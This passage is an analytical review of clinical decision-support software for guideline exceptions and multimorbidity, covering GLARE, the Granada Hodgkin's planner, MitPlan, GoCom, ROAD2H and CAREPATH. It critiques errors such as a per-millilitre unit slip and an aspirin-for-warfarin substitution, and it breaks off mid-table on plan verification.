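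GLARE is a system for encoding and running guidelines. Computer scientists at the University of Eastern Piedmont and a large hospital in Turin began developing it in 1997. *Exceptions handling within GLARE clinical guideline framework* (Leonardi, Bottrighi and colleagues, 2012) extended it to handle exceptions, which most such software could not do. One example in the paper is a patient who develops heart failure during treatment for trauma (serious physical injury). The 2016 paper applied the extended method to a guideline for severe trauma.

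Heart failure can begin at any point in the trauma plan, but doctors know how to treat it. The engine can therefore store the response outside the plan as a trigger rule and check the rule's condition against the patient's data. Bottrighi and colleagues set out a format for such rules in their 2018 framework. For the trauma patient, a rule in this format could read:

- Condition: the record shows heart failure.
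- Response: start the plan for treating heart failure.
- Synchronisation: suspend the trauma plan while the heart-failure plan runs.

The software tracks suspensions in a graph with one node for each plan the patient is following. An arrow from plan A to plan B means A suspends B, and the engine runs only the plans that no arrow points to. When the rule fires, the software adds a node for the heart-failure plan and an arrow from it to the trauma plan. It also helps find a physician to take responsibility for the new plan. When the heart-failure plan ends, the software removes its node, and the trauma plan can resume. One rule can suspend several plans, as happens for the Turin patient with an ulcer and a blood clot.

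The engine can suspend a plan, abort it or let it continue. Suppose the trauma patient is waiting for surgery on a broken thigh bone. The surgeon might postpone the operation until the heart is stable, which amounts to suspending the plan and resuming it later. If the heart is too weak for an anaesthetic, the surgeon might abandon the operation and treat the fracture another way, so the engine should abort the original plan. Pain relief can usually continue alongside the heart treatment.

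An arrow in the graph suspends a whole plan, even though the doctor may want to stop only part of it. Large volumes of intravenous fluid, which some trauma patients need, can make heart failure worse. In the example, suspending the trauma plan would stop further recommendations for fluid, but it would also stop recommendations for controlling bleeding. Dividing the trauma plan into smaller plans that the engine can suspend separately would avoid this, but this requires more rules about how the pieces fit together.

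Resuming a suspended plan can also be difficult. Heart failure is usually lifelong, so if its plan includes long-term follow-up, that plan may never end, and the trauma plan will stay suspended until someone intervenes. A safer rule would suspend the trauma plan only during emergency treatment of the heart. Even then, the engine should recheck the patient's condition before resuming the trauma plan, because a dose or operation that was suitable when the plan was suspended may no longer be.

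Finally, as with the nerve damage in Boyd's patient, the rule does nothing if nobody has entered the heart failure in the record.

Similar rules remain in use despite these limits. *Automated Monitoring of Adherence to Evidenced-Based Clinical Guideline Recommendations* describes software that generates such rules directly from encoded recommendations and uses them to check whether care follows the guideline. *Transforming evidence-based clinical guidelines into implementable clinical decision support services* describes the CAREPATH project on multimorbidity, in which every rule has a triggering condition and most rules run when the clinician's application requests advice.

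### Replanning treatment for Hodgkin's disease

Software from Sánchez-Garzón's group at the University of Granada regenerates the rest of the treatment plan instead of starting a second plan beside the first. The group worked from a Spanish national protocol for Hodgkin's disease in children and adolescents. Cancer protocols suit this kind of software because they specify drugs, doses and intervals in detail.

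The software uses hierarchical task network planning, which breaks a large task into smaller ones until each is something a person can do. For every large task, the encoded guideline contains one or more methods, each listing the conditions under which it applies and the subtasks that replace the large task. When the patient is a girl in staging group 1, the method for "treat Hodgkin's disease" produces two cycles of a drug combination called OPPA, an evaluation, two cycles of a combination called COPP, and two more evaluations. Other methods break each cycle into individual doses. The planner also works out when each dose should start and finish, and which staff and equipment it requires.

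The planner has to schedule months of treatment without knowing how the patient will respond. It therefore assumes that the tumour will disappear completely and that no complications will arise. Milla-Millán, Fdez-Olivares and colleagues (2013), in *Knowledge-Driven Adaptive Execution of Care Pathways Based on Continuous Planning Techniques*, describe how the software corrects these assumptions as treatment proceeds:

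1. The planner generates a plan from the encoded guideline and the patient's record.
2. The responsible clinician approves the plan.
3. The software lists the results that the plan expects and when to check each one. For example, a patient called Carl should have a good level of neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, on day 10.
4. Staff carry out the next task, and the software updates the record.
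5. If the record matches the expected result, treatment continues. If it does not, the planner returns to step 1 and generates a new plan for the remaining treatment.

The record includes the tasks that staff have already completed, so the new plan does not repeat them. The new plan also reschedules everything that depends on the change. For instance, if low platelets delay one chemotherapy cycle, the later cycles and the staff bookings can move with it. With a trigger rule that only adds a transfusion, someone would have to reschedule these separately.

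Generating a new plan for every small problem also has disadvantages, because staff may have reserved equipment for the old plan and the clinician must review the new one. Sánchez-Garzón and colleagues therefore propose trying the smallest repair first. If a patient's body mass index changes, a rule adjusts only the remaining doses. If a nurse is unavailable, a rule assigns another. The software returns to the planner only when such repairs are not enough, for example when the tumour has shrunk less than expected, so the patient needs a different treatment. The proposal was at an early stage, and the group had not yet evaluated the repair strategy.

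The Hodgkin's study also changed where the model places exceptions. In the group's earlier work, programmers inserted a task for each exception at every point where it might occur. With that approach, the girl's four chemotherapy cycles would need four copies of the task that checks for low neutrophils. The newer version puts all exception rules in a separate branch, which the planner consults whenever the record contains an unresolved exception.

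The model now has 63 tasks, including 11 in the exception branch. Sánchez-Garzón and colleagues calculate that it would have 278 if it repeated every exception wherever it might occur. They call this the worst case for the older method, so the reduction may be smaller in practice. Still, a programmer who needs to change a drug dose can edit one rule instead of searching for every copy and perhaps missing one. The smaller model should reduce such errors, but it does not make the rules themselves more accurate.

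### The rule for low neutrophils

Neutrophils fight bacteria, and chemotherapy often reduces their number. The drug filgrastim stimulates the bone marrow to make more. The protocol calls for up to ten daily doses of filgrastim after the current chemotherapy cycle, with a blood test on the seventh day to see whether the patient still needs the drug. The Granada group encoded this as two rules.

1. A blood test during a chemotherapy cycle shows an abnormal neutrophil count. The monitoring software adds an exception to the record, with its medical code, the date, the treatment phase and the status "detected".
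2. The planner finds the unresolved exception and selects the rule for a patient in a chemotherapy cycle.
3. The rule waits for the cycle to end and changes the treatment phase to "growth factors". It then schedules six daily doses of 5 micrograms per kilogram of body weight and a neutrophil test on day 7.
4. If the count is still below 3,000 on day 7, a second rule schedules four more daily doses. The next chemotherapy cycle then starts according to the protocol's 28-day interval.

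A child weighing 40 kilograms would receive 200 micrograms a day and at most 2,000 micrograms in total. Under both rules, how staff give the drug also depends on the platelet count. They usually inject it under the skin, but if platelets are below 20,000, they give it into a vein, presumably to avoid bleeding at the injection site.

The change of phase in step 3 affects how the planner responds to the next low count. A low count normally leads to six doses, but in the "growth factors" phase the patient has already had six, so a low count leads to four. Without the phase, the planner would have to search the treatment history to tell these situations apart.

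In the published rules, the code that activates the first rule means "neutrophil count abnormal", and the rule's only other condition is that the patient is in a chemotherapy cycle. An abnormal count can be high as well as low, and steroids, which are common in lymphoma treatment, can raise it. The protocol's text explicitly requires a count below the normal range, so the monitoring software would have to create the exception only for low counts. If it created one for high counts too, the rule would prescribe a drug that raises them further.

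The paper also gives both thresholds per millilitre, which is almost certainly a mistake for per microlitre. A healthy adult has roughly 2,000 to 7,000 neutrophils per microlitre of blood, so 3,000 per microlitre is a plausible count at which to stop filgrastim. A count of 3,000 per millilitre is only 3 per microlitre, which means almost no neutrophils. The platelet threshold makes sense only per microlitre for the same reason.

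A doctor would probably notice the mistake or understand the rule despite it. When a computer runs the rule, the mistake's effect depends on how the hospital's record supplies the number. The table below shows two hypothetical children on day 7. Ana has 500 neutrophils per microlitre and needs more filgrastim, while Ben has 5,000 and can stop.

| How the software reads the count | Ana | Ben | Result |
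|---|---|---|---|
| Number per microlitre, unit ignored | 500: continue | 5,000: stop | Both correct |
| Converted to number per millilitre | 500,000: stop | 5,000,000: stop | Ana misses four doses |
| Thousands per microlitre, unit ignored | 0.5: continue | 5: continue | Ben gets four unnecessary doses |

The rule works for both children only if the software ignores the unit and the laboratory happens to use the one that was probably intended. Converting units properly makes Ana's treatment worse, so the same rule could pass its tests in one hospital and fail in another. The platelet threshold has the same problem. After proper conversion, a dangerously low count of 10,000 platelets per microlitre becomes 10 million per millilitre, which is far above the printed cutoff, so the plan would schedule injections under the skin.

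The slip may be in the printed paper but not in the software. Even so, it shows that replanning gives little protection against a mistake in the rules. Milla-Millán and colleagues write that their planning process guarantees adherence to the guideline, but the planner follows the encoded version of it. If the encoded threshold were wrong, a new plan that withheld filgrastim from Ana would still count as adherent.

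### What the simulations tested

The Granada group identified 15 exceptions in the Hodgkin's protocol. Ten rules cover 13 of them.

| Exceptions | Number of rules | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in height, weight gain, weight loss | 1 | Recalculate body mass index and adjust the remaining doses |
| Abnormal platelet count | 2 | Delay treatment the first time; later, transfuse platelets and resume the next day |
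| Abnormal white cell count | 2 | Delay treatment the first time; later, transfuse white cells and resume the next day |
| Abnormal neutrophil count, neutropenia (too few neutrophils) | 2 | Give filgrastim as described above |
| Severe damage to the nerves that control movement or sensation | 1 | Skip one dose of the drug responsible, then halve its remaining doses in that cycle |
| Infection with the chickenpox virus, rash | 1 | Give an antiviral drug for seven days and test for the virus |
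| Fever, infection | 1 | Give antibiotic tablets twice a day, with extra protection for some patients having radiotherapy |

The protocol names the other two exceptions but gives no response to them, so the programmers had none to encode. They are acute stomatitis, a painful inflammation of the mouth, and graft-versus-host reaction, in which transplanted immune cells attack the patient's body. Both are well known in cancer care, and stomatitis is a common side effect of chemotherapy.

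To test the rules, Sánchez-Garzón and colleagues created six simulated patients, one for each combination of sex and the protocol's three staging groups. After each treatment step, a simulator could generate an exception at random, but only one that the step could reveal, such as an abnormal neutrophil level after a blood count. The group concludes that the software can detect all the predictable exceptions and handle them as the protocol specifies, apart from the two with no specified response.

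Milla-Millán and colleagues describe a similar test in more detail, using one simulated boy in group 1 and a simplified version of the protocol. His original plan had 131 tasks. The simulator produced 20 deviations, and the software detected each one and adapted the plan. The boy ended up with 193 tasks, including 14 radiotherapy sessions added after his tumour only partly disappeared.

These tests are useful for checking whether the parts of the software work together. Replanning 20 times without losing track of completed treatment is difficult. The software also found every problem the simulator chose, but the programmers had already modelled those problems, so this result is close to what the design should produce. The tests could not measure how often real patients would have exceptions outside the list, and Sánchez-Garzón and colleagues leave unforeseen exceptions to future work.

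The tests also did not measure how quickly the software would detect a problem. In the single-patient experiment, it checked for fever and low blood counts only at the end of each drug dose. If a child developed a fever the day after a dose, the software would not respond until the next dose. Milla-Millán's team acknowledged this delay and planned to reduce it.

Exceptions that occur together are a more serious problem. Fever in a child with very few neutrophils is an emergency, because an infection can become life-threatening within hours. Doctors usually give intravenous antibiotics in hospital immediately. None of the ten published rules covers this combination. Following them as printed would mean treating the fever with antibiotic tablets, and the low count with filgrastim after the chemotherapy cycle ended. The simulator in the single-patient test could produce both problems at once,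 but the encoded responses were only four doses of the same antibiotic and ten of filgrastim.

The published table may abbreviate the protocol, and an oncologist would probably reject this advice. But the software would pass the test, because each rule fires when it should and produces the response that the programmers encoded. Only someone who knows that the two findings mean something different together could find the error or write a rule to detect it.

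Under the published procedure, a clinician approves the original plan and every new one. With the 20 deviations in the same experiment, that could mean approving 21 plans for one child, many of them nearly identical, and it is unclear whether clinicians could do that much checking. A display that showed only what had changed would make this easier. The version of the software in the six-patient study had no interface for clinicians, although its designers expected to add one.

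### Exceptions that no rule covers

Sánchez-Garzón's group hopes to fill some of a guideline's gaps with responses from other guidelines. It labels exceptions with codes from the Unified Medical Language System, a large standard vocabulary. If the Hodgkin's protocol gives no treatment for stomatitis but another cancer guideline does, the software could search for the stomatitis code and show the doctor that guideline's advice.

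This is a sensible way to find suggestions, but a matching code is not enough to justify applying one automatically. The other guideline may have been written for patients taking different drugs, or for cases where a short delay in chemotherapy does little harm. The software would need to compare those conditions as well as the name of the exception. The group presents the search as support for a doctor's decision, which seems right.

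A planner can also try to assemble a response that nobody has written in advance. *Coping with exceptional patients in META-GLARE* describes a later version of GLARE with goal-based planning, which searches for actions that would achieve a stated goal. The search may find a useful combination that the guideline's writers did not consider. However, it can choose only from actions whose effects someone has already described, and if a description omits a side effect, a harmful combination could look acceptable.

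Checking the plan's expected results can detect some unforeseen exceptions. Suppose an unrelated virus, which nobody listed as a possible exception, lowers Carl's neutrophil count. The check on day 10 still fails, because it depends on the count and not on the cause. The engine would then apply the usual response to low neutrophils, which may not suit a patient with that virus. An exception that affects nothing the plan measures would go undetected.

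In those cases, a clinician has to notice the problem and report it to the software. Sánchez-Garzón and colleagues make this the last stage of their repair strategy, in which the clinician also adds, removes or rearranges tasks until the planner can continue from the new situation. They suggest that such changes could become new rules, so that the software could handle the same problem in later patients. But this would turn one doctor's improvised solution into standard advice, and they recognise that the software would need a way to verify changes before using them.

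Developers can decide in advance what a program should do when a case goes beyond the knowledge encoded in it. *Designing an automated clinical decision support system to match clinical practice guidelines* describes how a team did this for ATHENA-Opioid Therapy, a system for treating chronic pain. Clinical experts and the people encoding the guideline met about 30 times over nine months. They accepted that they could not encode all medical knowledge, and identified concepts that were hard to define or depended on data missing from the records. For example, experts did not agree on the criteria for a failed trial of an opioid. The team treated such concepts as boundaries of the system and specified what the program should do at each one.

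The Hodgkin's planner could handle stomatitis the same way. Stomatitis is already on its list of exceptions, so the software could pause the affected doses, alert the oncologist and make clear that the protocol doesn't specify a response.

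## How plans for several diseases are combined

The Hodgkin's planner follows one guideline. A patient with several diseases may need advice from five or six, and a system that combines them must find and handle each conflict. *Drug-disease and drug-drug interactions*, which examines 12 UK guidelines, cites an estimate that adverse drug events cause 6.5% of unplanned hospital admissions in the UK. When such an admission ends in death, the cause is usually bleeding or kidney injury. Doctors could predict many of these events from the patient's other drugs and diseases, so software has a fair chance of preventing some of them.

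### When two recommendations clash

Most recommendations have the form "if this condition holds, take this action". Two of them clash for a patient when:

1. both conditions can hold for that patient at the same time, and
2. the two actions oppose each other.

ACE inhibitors, such as lisinopril, slow kidney damage in many patients who leak protein into their urine. They also lower blood pressure. Consider two recommendations, both simpler than real ones:

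- If the patient has chronic kidney disease with protein in the urine, give an ACE inhibitor.
- If the patient faints because their blood pressure drops when they stand up, avoid drugs that lower blood pressure.

A patient with kidney disease may also have fainted, and so meet the conditions of both recommendations. The recommendations then clash, because the first calls for a drug that the second rules out. They do not clash if the patient has never fainted. "Raise the dose if systolic pressure is above 140" and "lower the dose if it is below 100" call for opposite actions, but they do not clash because no single reading can meet both conditions.

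The fainting recommendation does not mention ACE inhibitors, so a program that only compared the wording would find no conflict. The program also needs a drug database that lists ACE inhibitors among the drugs that lower blood pressure. Reading each guideline separately does not help much, because research published in 2026 found that most conflicts arise only in patients with both conditions.

Bottrighi and colleagues point out that two treatments interact only if their effects overlap in time, so an antibiotic that the patient finished a month ago usually won't interact with a new treatment. An extension of their system, META-GLARE, classifies interactions as certain, possible or impossible given the timing of the two plans.

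"Oppose" is the hardest term to define. One guideline may recommend warfarin and another the antibiotic amoxicillin. These instructions do not contradict each other, but amoxicillin strengthens the effect of warfarin and makes bleeding more likely. A useful test has to detect harmful combinations as well as contradictory instructions, and each kind requires different knowledge.

| Kind of clash | Example | What the software must know |
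|---|---|---|
| Start and stop | One guideline starts aspirin, another rules out all anti-inflammatory painkillers | Which drugs belong to which class |
| Opposite effects | One treatment should lower blood pressure, another should raise it | The effects of each drug |
| Harmful combination | Warfarin with amoxicillin | Which drugs are dangerous together |

Once a clash is found, a doctor still has to decide what to do about it. For the patient with kidney disease who faints, the doctor might try a low dose, stop another drug that lowers blood pressure, or decide that the risk of a broken hip is more urgent than slow kidney damage.

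### Why nobody can write a guideline for every combination

Each of *n* diseases is either present or absent in a patient, so there are 2ⁿ possible combinations. One combination includes no disease and *n* include only one, which leaves 2ⁿ − *n* − 1 combinations of two or more diseases that would each need their own guideline.

| Diseases | Pairs | Combinations of two or more |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 26 |
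| 10 | 45 | 1,013 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,048,555 |
| 60 | 1,770 | about 1.15 billion billion |

One alternative is a guideline for multimorbidity in general. *Implementation of the German Clinical Practice Guideline for Multimorbidity* reports a pilot trial of a digital tool for such a guideline. The guideline helps general practitioners manage the patient as a whole rather than focus on particular diseases. The paper cites a review that found 20 guidelines on multimorbidity or on taking many drugs, none of which had a digital version. General guidance may help a doctor set priorities, but detecting that two particular drugs are dangerous together requires more specific knowledge.

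Software that works out the clashes for each patient does not need an entry for every combination, because it can reuse the same fact about warfarin for every patient who takes it. But checking drugs in pairs is not always enough. Boyd's 79-year-old patient would take hydrochlorothiazide, lisinopril and naproxen, a combination doctors call the "triple whammy" because each drug weakens a different part of the system that keeps blood flowing through the kidneys. A program that checked only pairs could rate each pair as a modest risk and miss the larger risk of taking all three.

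The four methods below differ mainly in where the solution to a clash comes from.

| Method | Source of the solution | What the doctor receives |
|---|---|---|
| MitPlan | A library of replacement rules | A timed plan |
| GoCom | Alternatives within the guidelines | Plans without detected conflicts, with explanations |
| ROAD2H | Alternatives within the guideline, ranked by preferences and goals | One or more care plans |
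| CAREPATH | Agreement among clinicians before encoding | Advice and ready-made orders |

### Searching for a plan at the lowest cost

Martin Michalowski, Szymon Wilk and colleagues treat multimorbidity as a search problem. Their system, which *MitPlan* (2021) describes in full, takes in the patient's data and preferences, the costs of possible actions, and how far ahead the physician wants to plan. Each guideline is a graph of tests, decisions and treatments that ends in a goal. A separate library contains revision rules, such as "if the plan includes both A and B, replace B with C", so a programmer can add a rule without changing the guidelines.

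The planner then works as follows:

1. It loads the graphs for the patient's diseases and the revision rules that apply to them.
2. It looks for a route through every graph to its goal.
3. It rejects any set of routes that contains a known adverse interaction, unless a revision removes the interaction.
4. It picks the cheapest of the remaining plans and returns it as a list of actions with start times and durations.

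Revisions carry a higher penalty than ordinary steps, so the planner favors a route that avoids a clash over one that needs a repair. A rule can also involve three or more steps, so the library could include one for the "triple whammy", a harmful interaction among three drugs.

The first version of the software repaired one interaction at a time, and the final plan depended on the order of the repairs. This is a weakness because a replacement drug may clash with something else. *MitPlan 2.0* (2021) puts all the revisions into a single search, so the planner can take such clashes into account.

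"Cost" in the newer version can mean money, the burden of treatment or the risk that the patient will stop taking a drug. One example concerns the choice between warfarin, at about $55 a year, and dabigatran, at about $1,200. Warfarin requires regular blood tests, which are a burden. The developers assume that the same visits make patients more likely to keep taking it. They minimise

0.2 × money + 0.6 × burden + 0.2 × risk of stopping.

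Suppose, for simplicity, that the worse drug on each measure scores 1 and the better one scores 0. Warfarin's weighted total is then 0.6 and dabigatran's is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, so the planner chooses dabigatran, which has the lower total. If the patient minds the blood tests less and the weights change to 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, warfarin's total is 0.4 and dabigatran's is 0.6, so the planner chooses warfarin.

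MitPlan's formula has no term for strokes prevented or bleeds caused. Both drugs lead to the goal at the end of the graph, so the planner treats them as equally successful. By contrast, MobiGuide's calculation for the same disease gave a value to each state of health. A doctor could add an outcome term to MitPlan's formula, and probably should, but would then need good estimates of these outcomes for patients with that combination of diseases.

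The main limitation is that the planner can detect only the interactions covered by rules in its library. If a rule is missing, it may return an unsafe plan, as the developers acknowledge. Clinical experts need a long time to write the rules, although existing collections of drug interactions could supply some of them. In the group's later work on this problem, *Using graph rewriting to operationalize medical knowledge* (2023) gives revisions a formal definition and a standard vocabulary, and *Towards an AI Planning-Based Pipeline for the Management of Multimorbid Patients* (Rao, Michalowski and colleagues, 2022) describes progress towards software that turns patient data into a finished plan.

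There is little evidence that the plans are good. In an early test on cases that combined kidney disease, atrial fibrillation and high blood pressure, MitPlan found a plan for every patient, but any plan counted as a success, whether or not it was a good one.

Doctors may be better judges of a plan if they can see the reasons for it. *Provision and evaluation of explanations within an automated planning-based approach* (2024) added explanations of why each action is in the plan, why the planner made each revision, and how factors such as price affected the choice. Twenty-one physicians from two specialties, with two levels of experience, rated the explanations as acceptably faithful and understandable. They cared most about the clinical reasons for an action. The study's abstract reports no test of whether the explanations helped anyone catch a faulty plan. The explanations seem least likely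 to help when the library lacks a rule, because the planner then makes no revision to explain.

### Comparing treatment goals

GoCom, by Alexandra Kogan, Mor Peleg and colleagues, starts from the goal of each treatment. It developed from *Goal-driven management of interacting clinical guidelines for multimorbidity patients* (Kogan, Tu and Peleg, 2018), which used the physiological effects of drugs to combine guidelines.

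The guidelines are written in PROforma, with extra labels that state the goal and effects of each task in standard medical codes. When a doctor records a new diagnosis or treatment, the engine runs the relevant guidelines on the patient's data. GoCom arranges the results as one tree per disease, with broad goals such as "treat ulcer" near the top and specific treatments at the ends of the branches. It then compares the trees to find conflicts and searches the guidelines for alternatives. According to Kogan (2022), the algorithm is designed to satisfy as many goals as possible while minimising negative effects. The doctor receives the alternative plans with explanations and makes the final choice.

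Counting satisfied goals is a crude way to score plans if every goal has the same weight. Preventing a stroke matters more than relieving mild heartburn, but a plan that met three minor goals could outscore one that met only the important one. The safeguard is that the doctor makes the final choice.

*Towards a goal-oriented methodology for clinical-guideline-based management recommendations* reports two tests in which participants wrote treatment plans for realistic cases with and without GoCom.

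| | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 sixth-year medical students | 27 sixth-year students and interns |
| Cases | 2 | 6 |
| Completeness without and with GoCom | 0.44 and 0.71 | 0.31 and 0.78 |
| Correctness without and with GoCom | 0.91 and 0.98 (not significant) | 0.68 and 0.83 |

Completeness rose substantially with GoCom in both tests. The second test is more informative because its cases left more room for mistakes, and correctness also rose in that test. But the participants were beginners, and experienced doctors would presumably forget less and so gain less. The research team also chose the cases, and GoCom's knowledge presumably covered them. Even with GoCom, correctness in the second test was well below 1.

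In that version, GoCom detected only two kinds of conflict: starting and stopping drugs from the same class, and goals with opposite physiological effects. By this description, it would have missed the interaction between warfarin and amoxicillin, because both guidelines start a drug and the danger comes from effects that add up.

CAPABLE's *Final version of refined backend DSS including all components* (2024) describes pilots of a later version in live cancer care at two centres, where the system checked drugs that doctors had prescribed as well as those that guidelines recommended. GoCom handled more than 460 medication requests and recommendations, examined 803 pairs and detected 328 interactions. The same interaction can be counted more than once, because each new prescription triggers another check of everything the patient takes. These figures measure workload and do not show whether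 any patient came to less harm.

In the project's demonstration, a fictional patient with melanoma develops a rash from her cancer drug, and the doctor prescribes an antihistamine. GoCom warns that it interacts with two of her other drugs. The doctor discusses the risk with her and leaves the treatment unchanged. When the system later recommends a thyroid hormone, GoCom reports one new interaction and repeats the two old ones, and the doctor again makes no change. Both decisions may be right, but a doctor who sees the same warnings after every prescription has little reason to read them closely. The developers tried to reduce the problem by putting recommendations and warnings into one message, which saves clicks but does not remove the repeated warnings.

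### Weighing recommendations as arguments

Argumentation systems treat each recommendation as a claim that other claims can defeat. In *Resolving Conflicts in Clinical Guidelines using Argumentation* (Čyras and Oliveira, 2019), each recommendation has an action, the bodily property it affects, the direction of the effect, and a strength from −1 ("must not") through 0 ("may") to 1 ("must"). The system also uses the patient's condition, the goals of treatment, the patient's preferences among actions and the clinician's priorities among goals.

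The system starts by assuming that every recommendation applies. It treats contradictory recommendations as attacking each other, and a preference can reverse an attack so that the preferred recommendation prevails. The system then collects sets of recommendations that contain no contradictions and selects the sets that best serve the goals. Čyras and Oliveira prove that the sets are free of conflict, but their proof covers only the conflicts in the system's list.

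In one example, a patient has bleeding in the stomach or gut. One recommendation is to give an anti-inflammatory drug such as aspirin to reduce clotting, and the other is to avoid aspirin because it makes such bleeding more likely. If aspirin is the only drug available and the patient insists on treatment, the system follows the first recommendation. If the patient has no preference and the clinician cares more about bleeding, it follows the second.

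It is good that both people have a say. But a patient who is bleeding and wants a pill probably doesn't want more bleeding, and a system that lets the wish for a pill settle the matter misrepresents the patient's preference. Some recommendations should hold regardless of preferences, or at least require a conversation before a preference can override them.

Čyras and Oliveira also suggest that the doctor could avoid the conflict by choosing a different anti-inflammatory drug, such as ibuprofen. Ibuprofen is an alternative to aspirin in the hierarchy of drug classes, but it would be a poor choice for this patient because it can also cause stomach bleeding and does not protect against clots the way aspirin does.

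Domínguez, Prociuk and colleagues (2023), in *ROAD2H*, built the method into a commercial record system in Serbia for patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease who also have heart or kidney disease. Their worked example involves four recommendations:

- give a muscarinic antagonist, a type of inhaled drug that opens the airways;
- give a beta-agonist, another type that does the same job;
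- be aware that beta-agonists can disturb the heart's rhythm in patients with heart disease;
- vaccinate patients over 64 against pneumococcal infection.

The heart warning contradicts the beta-agonist, so the software puts them in separate proposed plans. One plan contains the muscarinic antagonist, the warning and the vaccine, and the other contains the beta-agonist and the vaccine. Neither plan contains a contradiction, but the warning is missing from the plan that includes the risky drug. The software also lists the contradictions for each recommendation, so a careful doctor could still find the warning there.

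Five lung specialists tried the system on 20 simulated patients, because the pandemic ruled out real ones. They agreed with its assessment of severity 97% of the time, and with one of its proposed plans 98% of the time. The second figure is easier to achieve because the system can propose several plans and only one has to be acceptable. The team encoded one guideline for lung disease and added warnings about drugs that are risky in heart or kidney disease, so the test did not combine two complete guidelines. Domínguez and colleagues agree that the approach needs testing with more guidelines and more diseases.

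*Evaluating the TMR Model for Multimorbidity Decision Support* (Grgurić, ten Teije and van Harmelen, 2024) assesses the format that ROAD2H uses for its recommendations. It finds that the format is one of the few that support automatic detection of adverse interactions, but that it is weak at reasoning about timing and dose. The weakness on dose matters for the patient with kidney disease who faints, because a lower dose may be best for him.

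### Reconciling guidelines before encoding

In the CAREPATH project, clinicians resolve the conflicts before anyone writes software. The project serves older people with several diseases who also have mild dementia or mild cognitive impairment, a lesser loss of memory or thinking. *Transforming evidence-based clinical guidelines into implementable clinical decision support services* describes how clinicians from Germany, Spain, Romania and the UK assessed the quality of 52 guidelines and selected 25. They approved, rejected or merged the recommendations through a modified Delphi process, in which experts give their views over several rounds until they reach agreement. This produced a single guideline with chapters on subjects such as heart failure, diabetes, nutrition and frailty.

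Clinicians and programmers then turned the text into flowcharts, wrote each rule in a table that both groups could read, and linked its terms to standard codes. They produced 296 rules in 65 services, which can display 346 different cards. Some cards let the doctor add an appointment, a referral or a laboratory test to the care plan with one click. Others contain text to read, usually because the advice was impractical to automate.

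This approach is attractive because people who treat such patients have thought about the conflicts. They can judge that strict blood sugar control is not worth the danger for a forgetful patient who might take insulin twice. None of the three programs above would work that out from drug classes and effects alone. Clinicians can also check the tables without learning a programming language.

The result, however, fits only the patients whom the group had in mind. If one of the 25 guidelines changes, someone has to work out which of the agreed compromises still hold. The group also left some conflicts for the doctor to resolve. For example, one step in the blood pressure flowchart is to consider starting one of four types of drug "by also checking possible contraindications", a check that a doctor might hope the software would do.

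In *A community-of-practice-based evaluation methodology for knowledge intensive computational methods*, Van Woensel, Tu and colleagues (2023) asked six research groups to solve the same multimorbidity cases with their own systems. The participants, who included developers of MitPlan, GoCom and META-GLARE, concluded that no single method offered a comprehensive solution. They compared features and did not score the quality of care, so the study does not identify a best system. The negative conclusion is more convincing because developers have reason to present their own work well.

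### Replacing warfarin with aspirin

META-GLARE keeps the guidelines separate and lets different doctors run them. Bottrighi and colleagues prefer this to merging the plans because doctors still think of each disease as having its own treatment, and because there are usually several ways to handle an interaction and the doctor should choose among them. The case of the Turin patient with a peptic ulcer and a deep vein clot shows how the system handles an interaction.

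Before the heart failure begins, the doctor treating the ulcer asks the software to look for interactions and selects the parts of the two guidelines to compare. This selection keeps the number of combinations manageable, but the software will miss any interaction outside the selected parts. In this case, it finds that the clot guideline may lead to warfarin and the ulcer guideline to amoxicillin, which treats infection with the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*, a common cause of ulcers.

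The software offers several ways to respond, such as delaying a treatment or changing part of a plan. The doctor chooses "replanning", which replaces warfarin with something that has the same goal. The software generates a combination of aspirin and omeprazole, a drug that reduces stomach acid. It then stores a trigger rule, like those for exceptions:

- Condition: the clot plan has reached the branch that contains warfarin, and the test for the bacterium is positive or has not yet taken place.
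- Response: remove warfarin from the clot plan, and add aspirin followed by omeprazole.

The test comes back positive, the rule fires, and the patient's clot plan now contains aspirin.

Aspirin is not an adequate treatment for a recent clot in a deep vein. Clinical guidelines generally recommend an anticoagulant for at least three months, and for most patients they now prefer newer ones, such as apixaban or rivaroxaban, to warfarin. Aspirin is a weaker option, used mainly to prevent another clot in people who have completed the first months of treatment and do not want to continue with an anticoagulant. A patient who gets aspirin too early faces a higher risk that the clot will grow, or break off and block an artery in the lungs. Aspirin can also cause ulcers, which this patient already has. Omeprazole reduces that risk but does not treat the clot.

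Replacing warfarin with aspirin is also a bigger change than the problem requires. A course of amoxicillin for this infection usually lasts one or two weeks. A doctor could keep the patient on warfarin, test her blood more often during the course and adjust the warfarin dose if necessary. If the ulcer were bleeding, the decision would be much harder, but that would be a reason to consult a specialist rather than assume that aspirin is an adequate substitute.

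The software made the swap because warfarin and aspirin share a goal in its knowledge base. Both drugs reduce clotting, but aspirin acts on platelets, which matter most in arteries, while anticoagulants such as warfarin act on the proteins that build most clots in veins. A broad label such as "prevent clotting" does not capture this difference.

Software can reasonably look for replacement drugs by finding ones that share the original drug's goal, but it should then check at least that the candidate works for this disease, works about as well as the original, and does not add a worse danger. More precise goal labels would help with the first check. If warfarin's goal were "treat a recent clot in a deep vein", aspirin would not match. However, these labels would take more work to write, and the software would make fewer automatic suggestions.

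Bottrighi and colleagues meant the case to illustrate the design of their software, whose prototype they were still building. They present aspirin with omeprazole as an example of an alternative plan and do not discuss whether it is the best treatment. The case still shows problems in the design that a better choice of drug would not fix.

The doctor treating the ulcer chooses the replacement, while another doctor is responsible for the clot. When the rule fires, the software updates the second doctor's screen and lets the treatment continue. The published procedure has no step for the second doctor to approve the loss of the main drug in the plan.

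The rule can also fire unnecessarily. If the doctor chooses warfarin before anyone has tested for the bacterium, the software replaces it as a precaution. If the test is then negative, the patient does not need amoxicillin, so there is no interaction to avoid. But by then the software has deleted the rule, and the case includes no other rule that would restore the warfarin.

When heart failure suspends both other plans, the engine recommends nothing for the clot, not even aspirin. Heart failure and bed rest both make clots more likely, so a doctor would normally keep treating the clot while treating the heart.

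## How an adapted plan can be checked before use

When the software replaced the Turin patient's warfarin with aspirin, every rule worked as designed, but she did not get adequate treatment for her clot. A check of the whole plan could have found the problem before her treatment changed, if someone had specified what to look for.

### Three meanings of "correct"

People who call a plan correct may be making any of three claims. The table uses penicillin allergy as an example.

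| Claim | Example | Who or what can establish it |
|---|---|---|
| The code matches the guideline | The encoded rule names the same drugs and doses as the text | People who compare the two, with help from tests |
| The plan satisfies a stated safety property | No run of the plan gives penicillin to a patient with a recorded allergy | A mathematical proof |
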